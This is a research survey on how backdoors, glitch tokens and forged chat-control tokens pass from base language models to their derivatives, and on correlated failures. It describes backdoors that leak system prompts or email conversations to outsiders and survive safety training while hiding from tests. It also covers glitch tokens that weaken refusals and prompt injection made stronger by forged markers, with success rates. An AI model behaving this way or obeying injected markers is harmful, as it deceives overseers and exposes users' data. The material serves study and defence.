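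In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as a trigger. A language model tracks each token's position, so it can learn to behave differently once a text passes a certain length, whatever the text says. Their backdoor made the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives it. After they planted the backdoor using programming data and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so an ordinary test would not have revealed it.

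A length trigger can also activate without an attacker. In a related test, the backdoored model used an email tool to send the conversation to an outsider in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 75% of those with 700 or more. The researchers did not fine-tune that version afterwards, so we don't know whether its backdoor would survive.

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because they measure very different behaviours (refusing to judge a film review, failing to pick up a box and leaking a system prompt) and the buyers' training differed just as much.

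### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known result on persistence comes from an older paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to put security holes into code when a trigger was present, then gave the models standard safety training. As Zhan and colleagues recount, the backdoors stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one set-up, the triggered models inserted slightly more security holes afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that the increase could be noise, or that the models had become better at the task.

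The behaviour also survived supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier work showed adversarial training may make a model better at recognising its trigger instead of removing the behaviour. A developer could then see the bad behaviour disappear from every test while the real trigger still worked.

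*Sleeper Agents* gives reason to doubt that safety training will remove a backdoor. The researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, so the study is evidence of how well such behaviour lasts, not how often it arises. Safety training did stop the harmful-compliance backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' pretraining study. It may cover harmful compliance more directly than it covers writing insecure code on a trigger.

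Huang and colleagues' experiments show that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor, leave it intact, weaken it, or change what its trigger does. They planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B agents and then fine-tuned the agents to install a second, different one. The first backdoor disappeared about 56% of the time. Among the 44 that survived in some form, 15 still worked, 10 had weakened, and in 19 the old trigger now set off the new action. An ordinary buyer wouldn't install a second backdoor, so 56% is not an estimate of how often normal fine-tuning removes a backdoor.

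### Does a backdoor pass through distillation?

In distillation, the student model starts from its own weights, not the teacher's. It can still learn the teacher's backdoor, depending on what the developer copies and which prompts the teacher answers.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether six existing kinds of backdoor pass from Llama 2 teachers to students trained on the teachers' answers to clean prompts. Each backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In triggered tests, the teachers complied 10% to 93% of the time, while every student complied less than 6% of the time. For a backdoor modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, the rate fell from 21.0% in the teacher to 5.7% in the student, only two points above the student's rate without the trigger. The students had almost no chance to learn the backdoors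 because the triggers were so rare in the prompts.

An attacker who expects distillation can make a backdoor more likely to survive it. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from words that are common in the developer's prompts, which gave the student a faint signal throughout its training. Up to about 60% of attacks worked on students, though some of these students had also lost much of their general safety. One Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it. A harmless version of the backdoor, which makes the model answer in French, gave clearer evidence of transfer, passing from a Llama 2 teacher to a Mistral student in 68.6% of triggered tests, compared with 3.3% without the trigger. Those two models come from different developers and share no weights, so distillation can carry a backdoor from one lineage into another.

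These students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain far more information than the words the teacher writes. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with training only on the teacher's written answers, using a backdoor that makes the model refuse to answer. Students trained only on the written answers refused 1.1% of triggered requests on average, barely more than before, while students that matched the teacher's probabilities on the same general prompts refused 57.5% on average and up to 85.5%. Neither group had seen an example of the backdoor in action.

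A student model trained on a backdoored teacher's written answers can learn the backdoor if some of the prompts contain the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), 150 of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, and the teacher answered those 150 with a fixed refusal. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, students in all three model families refused at least 95% of triggered requests.

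The Llama and Gemma students could learn the backdoor from the poisoned examples alone, so their refusals don't show that they inherited it from the teacher. Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using the same prompts with human-written answers and the fixed refusal on the 150 triggered ones. The Llama and Gemma students trained this way still refused 87% to 93% of triggered requests. Only the Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed the teacher, since it refused about 10% of the time without one.

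A student's backdoor can also differ from its teacher's. When the prompt ended in a two-letter string other than the trigger, the Llama teachers refused 71% of the time and their students refused 6% of the time. Testing the teacher for a backdoor is therefore weak evidence about the student, whatever the result.

A hypothetical backdoor in the Qwen base of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would be a greater worry than one in R1, its teacher, because the distilled model would start out with the base's backdoor. A backdoor in R1 would probably reach the distilled model only if some of the prompts used to generate its training data had triggered it.

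### When does ordinary fine-tuning clean a model?

Further fine-tuning does little to weaken a backdoor unless it uses new data. When Zhan and colleagues kept fine-tuning their 7-billion-parameter agent on the same 5,000 records, attack success fell only from 20% to 17% after 3,100 more updates, and to 16% after another 800. When they switched to 4,871 new records instead, it fell to 2% within 3,100 updates.

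The first-order analysis suggests a reason. Once a model fits its data well, the gradient from clean data becomes small, and so does its effect on the backdoor. New data makes the gradient large again. The comparison is confounded, because the new records came from failed attempts at tasks and the run that used them was longer. The researchers also didn't check whether the agent still performed its tasks as well.

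Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how strong the fine-tuning is. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) tested a model that reasons in internal states instead of words. After 25 passes through 9,000 clean examples at learning rates up to 0.00003, the backdoor was still at least 99% effective. Only a rate of 0.0001 combined with a setting that strongly shrinks the weights during training removed it completely. The model is unusual, but many ordinary fine-tunes, such as Tan and colleagues', are gentler than any of these runs.

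Survival rates can also vary a lot between similar experiments. An earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' study separated the attacker's tasks from the buyer's less strictly, and the ordinary backdoor kept a success rate of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest. With strict separation, the rates were 20% and 8%. Only two complete records appeared in both the insertion data and the buyer's data, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the overlap.

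A buyer's best chance of removing a backdoor is to train all of the model's weights for a long time on varied data that covers the situations where the backdoor would act. Such training can nearly eliminate an ordinary backdoor, as it did for Souly and colleagues. Light fine-tuning on an unrelated task is much less reliable, and so is any training that freezes weights or repeats old data to protect the model's existing skills. If the supplier designed the backdoor to survive fine-tuning, even fairly heavy training may leave most of it in place.

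The buyer also can't tell how much of a backdoor is left after fine-tuning. Every survival rate above comes from researchers who chose the trigger themselves. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger would have to scan the model for signs of a backdoor or retrain it specifically to remove one.

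## What faults come with a shared tokenizer?

A derivative that keeps its base model's tokenizer usually keeps many of the base's glitch tokens. It also keeps the same control tokens, the reserved markers that show the model who is speaking. Glitch tokens mostly cause garbled or irrelevant answers, though they can also weaken a model's refusals. Forged control tokens are often more dangerous, because an attacker can use them to pass off text in a document as a message from the user or the company. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested 256 popular chat tokenizers, and all of them turned forged markers in a message into real control tokens.

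### How a vocabulary gets tokens the model never learns

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most common pair of neighbours in a sample of text. Suppose the sample contains "hen" five times, "then" three times and "ten" twice. The vocabulary starts with single letters, and BPE adds four tokens:

1. "e" is followed by "n" ten times, more than any other pair, so BPE adds "en".
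2. "h" is followed by "en" eight times, so BPE adds "hen".
3. "t" is followed by "hen" three times, so BPE adds "then".
4. "t" is followed by "en" twice, so BPE adds "ten".

The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to any new text, so "when" becomes "w" and "hen". Real vocabularies are much larger, from 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 to 262,144 for Google's Gemma 4.

In the example, "en" has become useless because every word that contained it is now a single token. BPE never removes old tokens, so a model trained on this text would have "en" in its vocabulary but never see it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found many such tokens in real vocabularies.

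Other unused tokens arise because developers often build the vocabulary from different text than they use to train the model. StarCoder2, a family of programming models, has a public tokenizer dataset, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its strangest tokens. Several long ones came from a single document that repeated a string of dummy Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be, and several Swiss German words came from one file of solutions to a word game. If the model's training data contains little text of this kind, the model learns almost nothing about those tokens.

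The mismatch can be worse when a developer borrows a tokenizer. According to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026), many developers reuse an existing tokenizer by default, even when it suits their language or subject badly. Land and Bartolo found some of the highest numbers of under-trained tokens in models that used a large borrowed tokenizer and were trained from scratch on different data.

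### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found glitch tokens by accident while grouping the tokens of OpenAI's GPT models by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token. The same few odd strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", kept turning up when they searched for the token nearest the centre of each group. ChatGPT answered "distribute" when asked to repeat that string. A GPT-3 model responded to similar requests with evasions, unrelated words and insults.

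They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and asked ChatGPT to repeat the ones that had caused trouble. That left 374 problem tokens. About 133 were strange, while the other 241 merely confused the model and were often pieces of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics", which suggests that it had learned the piece well, but mostly as part of longer words.

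Many of the strange tokens looked like text from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that this text had been used to build the tokenizer but was not in the models' more carefully selected training data. Land and Bartolo's later measurements support that explanation.

### How to find them without trying every token

A model has an input table, with one row of numbers for each token it reads, and an output table, whose rows it uses to score each token as a candidate for the next one. Some models use a single table for both jobs, an arrangement known as tied embeddings. Land and Bartolo look for suspicious rows in a way that depends on the arrangement:

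- With separate tables, they measure the length (norm) of each input row. Training usually leaves the rows of unseen tokens close to zero.
- With tied embeddings, they average the output rows of tokens known to be unused, then look for other rows that point in nearly the same direction.

The distance in the tied case is

d = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

where e is a token's output row and u is the average row of the unused tokens. A value near 0 means that the two point the same way, so the model probably saw the token rarely or never.

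They then take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and ask the model to repeat each one. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every test prompt. They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, and found that tokens with suspicious rows had appeared less often in that data. Testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, while testing only the top 2% confirmed 175, so the shortcut missed few.

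### How many glitch tokens are there?

In 2024, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in Llama 2 7B, 53 in Mistral 7B v0.3 and 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B. Such tokens usually made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary.

Newer studies report much higher numbers. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searched for tokens that make a model most uncertain about what to write next. Of the 2,000 tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 1,839 failed. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and counted 11.9% to 19.5% of each model's vocabulary as glitch tokens.

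Most of the apparent growth probably comes from looser definitions and wider searches. The counts for Llama models with 8 billion parameters show how much these matter:

| Study | Model | What counted as a glitch token | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Llama 3 8B | Probability below 1% in every repetition prompt | 556 of 2,540 tested |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Failure in all three repetition prompts | 1,164 of 2,000 tested |
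| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Failure to repeat the token | 11,733 of 128,256 tested |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Failure to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 22,026 of 128,256 tested |

A model can fail to spell a token or count its letters even when it was well trained on that token. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same three tasks, and the tokens it flagged included common word pieces such as "doesn", from "doesn't". On average across seven models, the flagged tokens made up 2% to 3% of the text in three popular chat datasets. Tokens that common are unlikely to be under-trained, so the 11.9% to 19.5% range measures the share of tokens a model sometimes mishandles, not the share it barely saw in training.

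### Why fine-tuning leaves the fault in place

Suppose a model has separate input and output tables, and a certain token never appears in the fine-tuning data. The model never looks up that token's input row, so changing the row would not change the training loss, and the row's gradient is zero. The only thing that can change it is weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step. With AdamW, a common training algorithm, the row after n steps is

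row(after) = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ × row(before)

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay of 0.1 and 3,000 steps, the row shrinks by about 0.3%. If the developer uses no weight decay, it doesn't change at all.

Pretraining takes many more steps than fine-tuning and uses a higher learning rate. At an illustrative rate of 0.0003, the same decay would shrink an unseen row to less than a millionth of its starting size over 500,000 steps, which is why a very small input row is a useful warning sign. Fine-tuning then barely changes the row.

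Some developers set up weight decay differently. In the GPT-NeoX and Pythia models, it applied only to weights used in the current step, so the rows for unseen tokens stayed small but not near zero, though they still had no useful training.

LoRA and reinforcement learning don't do much to fix barely learned tokens either. LoRA usually freezes the input embedding table, so the rows for those tokens stay identical to the base model's. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which almost never contain a token it has barely learned.

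Tied embeddings behave differently because the model uses the same row to read a token and to score it as a possible next token. The model scores every token at every step. An unseen token is never the right answer, so training keeps pushing its score down, which changes its row. The rows of all unused tokens change in much the same way, so the model still doesn't learn what the token means.

A derivative can still differ from its base. If its new data contains the token, training can begin to repair the row. Fine-tuning also alters the layers that process the row, which may change whether a borderline token passes a test.

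### The same tokenizer can produce different faults

A tokenizer determines which tokens exist, but a model's training determines which of them it fails to learn. Land and Bartolo tested about 1,000 candidates in each of these models:

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
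| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer but are not derivatives of GPT-2. Their developers trained new weights on other data, which probably explains why both models have more glitch tokens than GPT-2. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed glitch token in both but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX has very few glitch tokens, probably in part because its developers used the same dataset to build the tokenizer and train the model. OLMo's developers used the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with different training data, and OLMo has more glitch tokens (178).

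As with jailbreaks, models can also share glitch tokens without sharing weights. Llama 3, Qwen and StableLM2 all use versions of a tokenizer that OpenAI built for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Land and Bartolo found some of the same faulty tokens in all three. They then tried those tokens on OpenAI's own models, whose weights are private, and every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Copying tokens from one model into another can also carry a fault across lineages, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*.

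### How much do base models and derivatives share?

Rakuten 7B, a Japanese derivative of Mistral 7B, gives some direct evidence that derived models inherit faulty tokens. Its developers added 16,000 tokens to the vocabulary and continued pretraining, a much bigger change than ordinary fine-tuning, but at least two of the faulty tokens that Land and Bartolo list for Rakuten also appear in their list for Mistral 7B. The extension also created new faulty tokens, including a fragment of the Japanese name for Waseda University.

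A leaked early version of Mistral's older "medium" model suggested that Mistral had built it from Llama 2 70B. Land and Bartolo found that the medium model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2 models, while Mistral's "large" model failed on a different set that is typically under-trained in Mistral's own smaller models. This is consistent with the medium model inheriting its faults from Llama 2, but a new model trained with Llama 2's tokenizer might have had some of the same problems.

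Li and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of models:

| Pair | Shared glitch tokens | Reported similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-chat and Vicuna-13B | 955 | 41.76% |
| Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat | 1,070 | 33.56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 1,827 | 65.04% |

The first pair, Vicuna and Llama2-13B-chat, is the closest to a test of inheritance, but it doesn't compare a base model with a fine-tune of it. Li and colleagues describe Vicuna as a fine-tuned version of Llama. Depending on the release, Vicuna started from either the Llama 2 base model or the original Llama, so at best it shares a base model with Llama2-13B-chat. The second pair shares a tokenizer and similar training but no weights, and its overlap is only eight points lower than the first pair's.

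These figures probably understate how many truly under-trained tokens a derivative keeps. The lists include common tokens that a model merely failed to spell or measure, and chat training can easily change such results. A better test would run Land and Bartolo's method on one raw checkpoint and many of its fine-tunes. The weight-decay calculation predicts that nearly all the small input rows would remain in the fine-tunes, though some tokens might behave differently.

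### How much harm do glitch tokens do?

Most of the harm is mundane. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, which one model described as a game about building forts. The model identified it correctly when the name was written as "fort awesome". Tang and colleagues tested five models by putting glitch tokens in questions about named things, sentences to copy and names in computer code. The models handled 45.2% of these correctly.

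Glitch tokens rarely appear in ordinary tests. Even under Tang and colleagues' broad definition, only 1.9% of questions across four standard benchmarks contained one. But if a company's product name is a glitch token, a model could still answer badly every time a customer asks about the product, and derivatives of the same base could all make similar mistakes.

Glitch tokens can also waste computing time. Li and colleagues found that answers to prompts containing them averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for prompts with only normal tokens.

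The evidence on safety is more worrying, though harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. When they encoded the same text with normal tokens, the rate fell to 6.1%, so the glitch tokens must have caused most of the unsafe answers.

In earlier work, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), the same team of Tang, Qi and colleagues found a far higher rate of unsafe answers, averaging 96.36% before a repair and 2.87% after it. The attacks also worked across model families and tokenizers, and on commercial systems. The gap between 96.36% and 23.4% is too large to treat either figure as a general estimate, and it may reflect how the team chose the tokens or requests. Both studies show that glitch tokens can help defeat refusals, but the attacks transfer between tokenizers, so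 they don't require a shared lineage.

### Repairing glitch tokens from outside the model

Deleting the BPE merge that creates a glitch token makes the tokenizer split the text into smaller, better-known pieces, but it can also break normal tokens. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.8-27B, it fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones, respectively, leaving both models with more faulty tokens than before. For example, Qwen's tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", so deleting the merge for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

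The GlitchPatch method leaves the tokenizer unchanged. For each glitch token, it searches the vocabulary for other token sequences that spell the same text, tests the most promising ones on the model and saves the best in a table. When someone later uses the model, software looks up each glitch token in the table and substitutes the saved sequence, without changing the text or the model's weights.

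Across the ten models, GlitchPatch fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens and reduced their average share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. It never replaces a normal token, so all the normal tokens still passed. Accuracy on the question, copying and code tasks rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. Some tokens have no other spelling in the vocabulary, including 5% of those in Qwen3.8-27B, and GlitchPatch can't repair them.

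The table fits only one set of weights, and Tang and colleagues say that a developer has to rebuild it after fine-tuning. Rebuilding takes 0.4 to 2.1 hours on eight high-end graphics processors for the models they tested. A base developer could publish its table, and many of the substitutions might work on derivatives, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

### Forged control tokens

Unlike glitch tokens, control tokens are ones that models learn thoroughly. A chat template uses them to mark where a user's message starts, where the company's instructions end and which text came from a tool, such as a search engine. They appear in every chat example the model is trained on, so it learns to treat them as real boundaries.

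An open-weight release includes both the template and the text form of each marker. If someone types that text in a message, a standard tokenizer converts it to the same reserved number the template uses. The model receives only numbers, so a forged marker is indistinguishable from a real one. This can make prompt injection more effective.

Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. Of these, 256 had a chat template, at least one relevant control token and a tokenizer that would load. All 256 tokenizers converted forged markers into control tokens. Developers often recommend a setting that makes the tokenizer treat special tokens in a message as plain text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers still converted at least one forged marker with it on.

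The setting misses control tokens that developers haven't labelled as special. The tokens it missed most often were the markers for tool use and for a model's reasoning, which are very important to AI agents. Of the 59 Qwen tokenizers, 84.7% remained vulnerable to forgery, compared with none of Meta's eight or Google's five.

Derivatives that copy the base's tokenizer files also copy these markers and the weakness they create. An attacker can read the markers in the public base release and try them on every such derivative, including private ones. Fine-tuning is unlikely to remove the weakness, since each new chat example trains the model further on the same markers. Switching to a template with different markers may make the old ones less effective, but the new ones will need protection too.

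Yang and colleagues showed how common the flaw is, but they didn't compare base models with their derivatives, so their study doesn't show how often a particular attack transfers within a lineage.

### How much do real markers add to an attack?

How often a model follows an injected instruction depends on whether the company's own instructions already warn against trusting the text that contains it. Yang and colleagues inserted the same instruction into 296 tasks and counted how often five models carried it out. In the main test, the company's instructions described the task but didn't warn about injected text. The last column shows the results with their defence, nameless tokenization, which stops forged text from becoming a real marker.

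| How the instruction appeared | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Without markers | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| With imitation markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| As a forged user message | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| As a forged company instruction | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| As a forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

A user message forged with the real marker succeeded almost every time, but text that only looked like a boundary came within about seven points. The real marker mattered more for forged tool results, perhaps because models are less likely to treat text as tool output without it. However, only two of the models had a tool role, and most of the difference came from Qwen3.8-27B.

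The researchers then added one sentence telling the models to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, this cut the success rate of plain injected instructions to 4.1% and 0.0%, but forged user messages still worked 98.3% and 99.0% of the time. Adding nameless tokenization lowered those rates to 50.0% and 23.3%. Real markers therefore help an attacker most when a company has already taken some precautions. The extra sentence's effect varied widely by model, stopping nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B and none on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

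*Token Injection* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference, showed that special tokens can also crash the software that runs a model, before the model writes anything. The fault is in the software, so it could affect unrelated models that run on it.

### Keeping text from becoming a marker

Nameless tokenization inserts the template's control tokens directly as numbers. It sends all other text through a copy of the tokenizer that has no text form for those tokens, so nothing a user types can produce one. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 altered versions of control markers. Without a defence, 27.3% put a real control token into the input. The recommended setting reduced this to 5.1%, and nameless tokenization reduced it to zero.

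Filters that delete or rewrite markers also blocked these forgeries, but they damage legitimate text, such as a programmer's question about a chat template. On 200 tasks that involved copying, examining or editing markers, models scored 59.9% with nameless tokenization and at most 24.1% with a filter. On ordinary tasks, nameless tokenization produced the same tokens as the standard method.

It also requires no change to the weights, so a company can add it to a derivative without retraining. But it can't stop attacks that rely on plain-language persuasion, and it made forged company instructions more successful. Yang and colleagues attribute this increase to the marker text, which remains in the user's message as ordinary words.

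In tests, models trained to keep instructions separate from data had stronger protection, and nameless tokenization did not protect them further. The training lowered accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on tasks without an attack.

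## Does a shared base make many systems fail together?

A shared base can make many systems fail together, but most of the evidence concerns models that share a developer, a design or a teacher model, and may not share any weights. Language models trained separately by different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so a shared base adds to an existing overlap. A flaw inherited by thousands of derivatives can cause a mass failure only if the same bad input reaches them, the safeguards around them miss it, and the systems can do harm.

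### What correlation does to the number of failures

Systems have correlated failures when they fail on the same input or event more often than they would if each failed independently. Suppose N systems each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures is Np whatever ρ is, but the variance is

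Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 systems each fail 5% of the time, 50 fail on average (these values, like those in later examples, are illustrative). With ρ = 0, the standard deviation is about 7, so the number of failures is nearly always between 30 and 70. With ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation is about 120. Because the number of failures can't go below zero, a spread that wide means that usually few systems fail, but occasionally hundreds do.

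The correlation doesn't tell us how bad the worst occasions are. Two quite different patterns both give p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.3:

- The systems act in lockstep on 30% of occasions and independently on the rest. All 1,000 fail together on 1.5% of occasions.
- About 15% of occasions knock out roughly a third of the systems, and the others cause no failures. All 1,000 practically never fail together.

Adding more systems doesn't solve the problem. If failures are independent, the share of systems that fail approaches 5% as N grows. With ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation of that share never drops below about 12 percentage points, however large N gets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same point about fleets of AI agents, also with illustrative numbers. Faults average out across a large fleet if each agent runs its own model, but a fault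 in a shared model affects every agent at once.

Correlation also weakens checking. Many companies use a second model to review the first one's work. If each fails with probability p, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose one model checks another's answers, and each makes errors on 10% of inputs. Both are wrong on 1% of inputs if their errors are independent, and on 3.7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. With that correlation, the checker misses 37% of the first model's mistakes instead of 10%.

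*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if one model writes code, another looks for security flaws and a third tests the result, a blind spot common to all three could let the same flaw through every stage. Using different models may not be enough to prevent this. In an experiment the paper cites, five coding agents, running 23 different models between them, wrote 48 programs to one specification, and the programs still had substantial failures in common.

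### The Windows precedent

Security researchers debated the same question about operating systems two decades ago. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited figures that put Microsoft Windows at 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, had already spread quickly through Windows machines because nearly all of them had the same flaws.

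Geer and his co-authors pointed out that a spare computer protects a company if the first one breaks down at random, but a worm that infects the first can also infect a spare with the same flaw. They recommended using more than one kind of system.

Schneier, who co-wrote the original argument, later criticised it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He observed that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of the more than one billion computers it might have reached, or at most 1%.

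Language models differ from Windows in ways that both lower and raise the risk of shared failure. Derivatives of a base model vary more than copies of Windows do, because fine-tuning changes the faulty part itself and can stop an attack from working. Someone also usually has to deliver a jailbreak to each system, whereas a worm copies itself. But Microsoft could send one patch to every copy of Windows, while the developer of a base model has no such way to update its derivatives.

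### Can a more accurate shared model make everyone worse off?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do damage even without a shock such as a computer worm or a crop disease.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the second firm to hire gets the second-ranked candidate.

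An independent ranking could serve the second firm better. Let σ be the first firm's ranking and π an equally accurate ranking made independently. The second firm's expected gain from using π instead of σ is

E[(π₁ − π₂) × 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the candidates that π ranks first and second. The last factor is 1 if the two rankings have different candidates at the top and 0 if they have the same one. The second firm gets a first choice instead of a second only when the top candidates differ. The gain is positive as long as the top-ranked candidate is still better on average than the runner-up in those cases, which is true in several standard models of ranking.

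Both firms may therefore choose a slightly more accurate algorithm even though they lose this benefit by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that each firm would rationally choose whatever the other did, although both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The harm disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture didn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Both papers assume that firms get identical advice. Derivatives of one base would give similar but not identical rankings, which should weaken the effect.

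### Does a shared base lead to the same mistakes?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with shared parts fail the same people. Their measure divides the observed rate at which every system fails a person by the rate that independence predicts:

H = P(all systems fail) / [P(system 1 fails) × … × P(system k fails)]

A value of 1 means no excess. The model and checker above, with ρ = 0.3, would score 3.7.

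Training several models on the same examples generally raised this score, compared with training them on different examples from the same source. The results for a shared base were mixed. In one experiment, models identified whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch had the most failures in common, followed by models that kept a base called CLIP frozen and trained only a small classifier on top. Fully fine-tuned versions of CLIP had the fewest.

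Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch all picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's derivatives avoided this because CLIP was trained on much broader data. With the language model RoBERTa, a frozen base again led to more shared failures than full fine-tuning. But a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged led to about as few shared failures as full fine-tuning, so the proportion of weights that two derivatives share is a poor predictor of how many failures they share.

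These experiments compared different ways of using one base model, or compared using a base model with not using one. They did not compare derivatives of one base with derivatives of several, which is the comparison that matters most for this question.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain why failures caused by shared data can be hard to overcome. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on a certain input. If three developers train such models on independent data, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. If they use the same data, training again can still help when the failure comes from chance events during training. But if it comes from a gap in the data, all three models share that gap and can fail together 10% of the time.

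The proofs cover simple classifiers, not language models. But by the same reasoning, a gap in a base model's pretraining data would affect every derivative that wasn't fine-tuned on data that filled it.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

The largest measurements come from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

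| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture, or design, after allowing for other differences. Separately trained models can share an architecture, so the 7.6 points don't measure the effect of shared weights. Both effects are much smaller than the 30-point gap in agreement between the average pair of models and random guessing. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

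One pair of models in the HELM data probably reflects a shared lineage. When Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model and its text-only Llama 3.1 70B were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which Kim and colleagues note is consistent with Meta having built the vision model on the text-only one. But two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. High agreement could be a sign of an undisclosed common origin, but it isn't proof.

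Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. When 20 firms each chose at random among the available models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' decisions had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3%. Model errors may not explain all of the difference, because every firm was filling the same job and some applicants may have been unsuitable for it.

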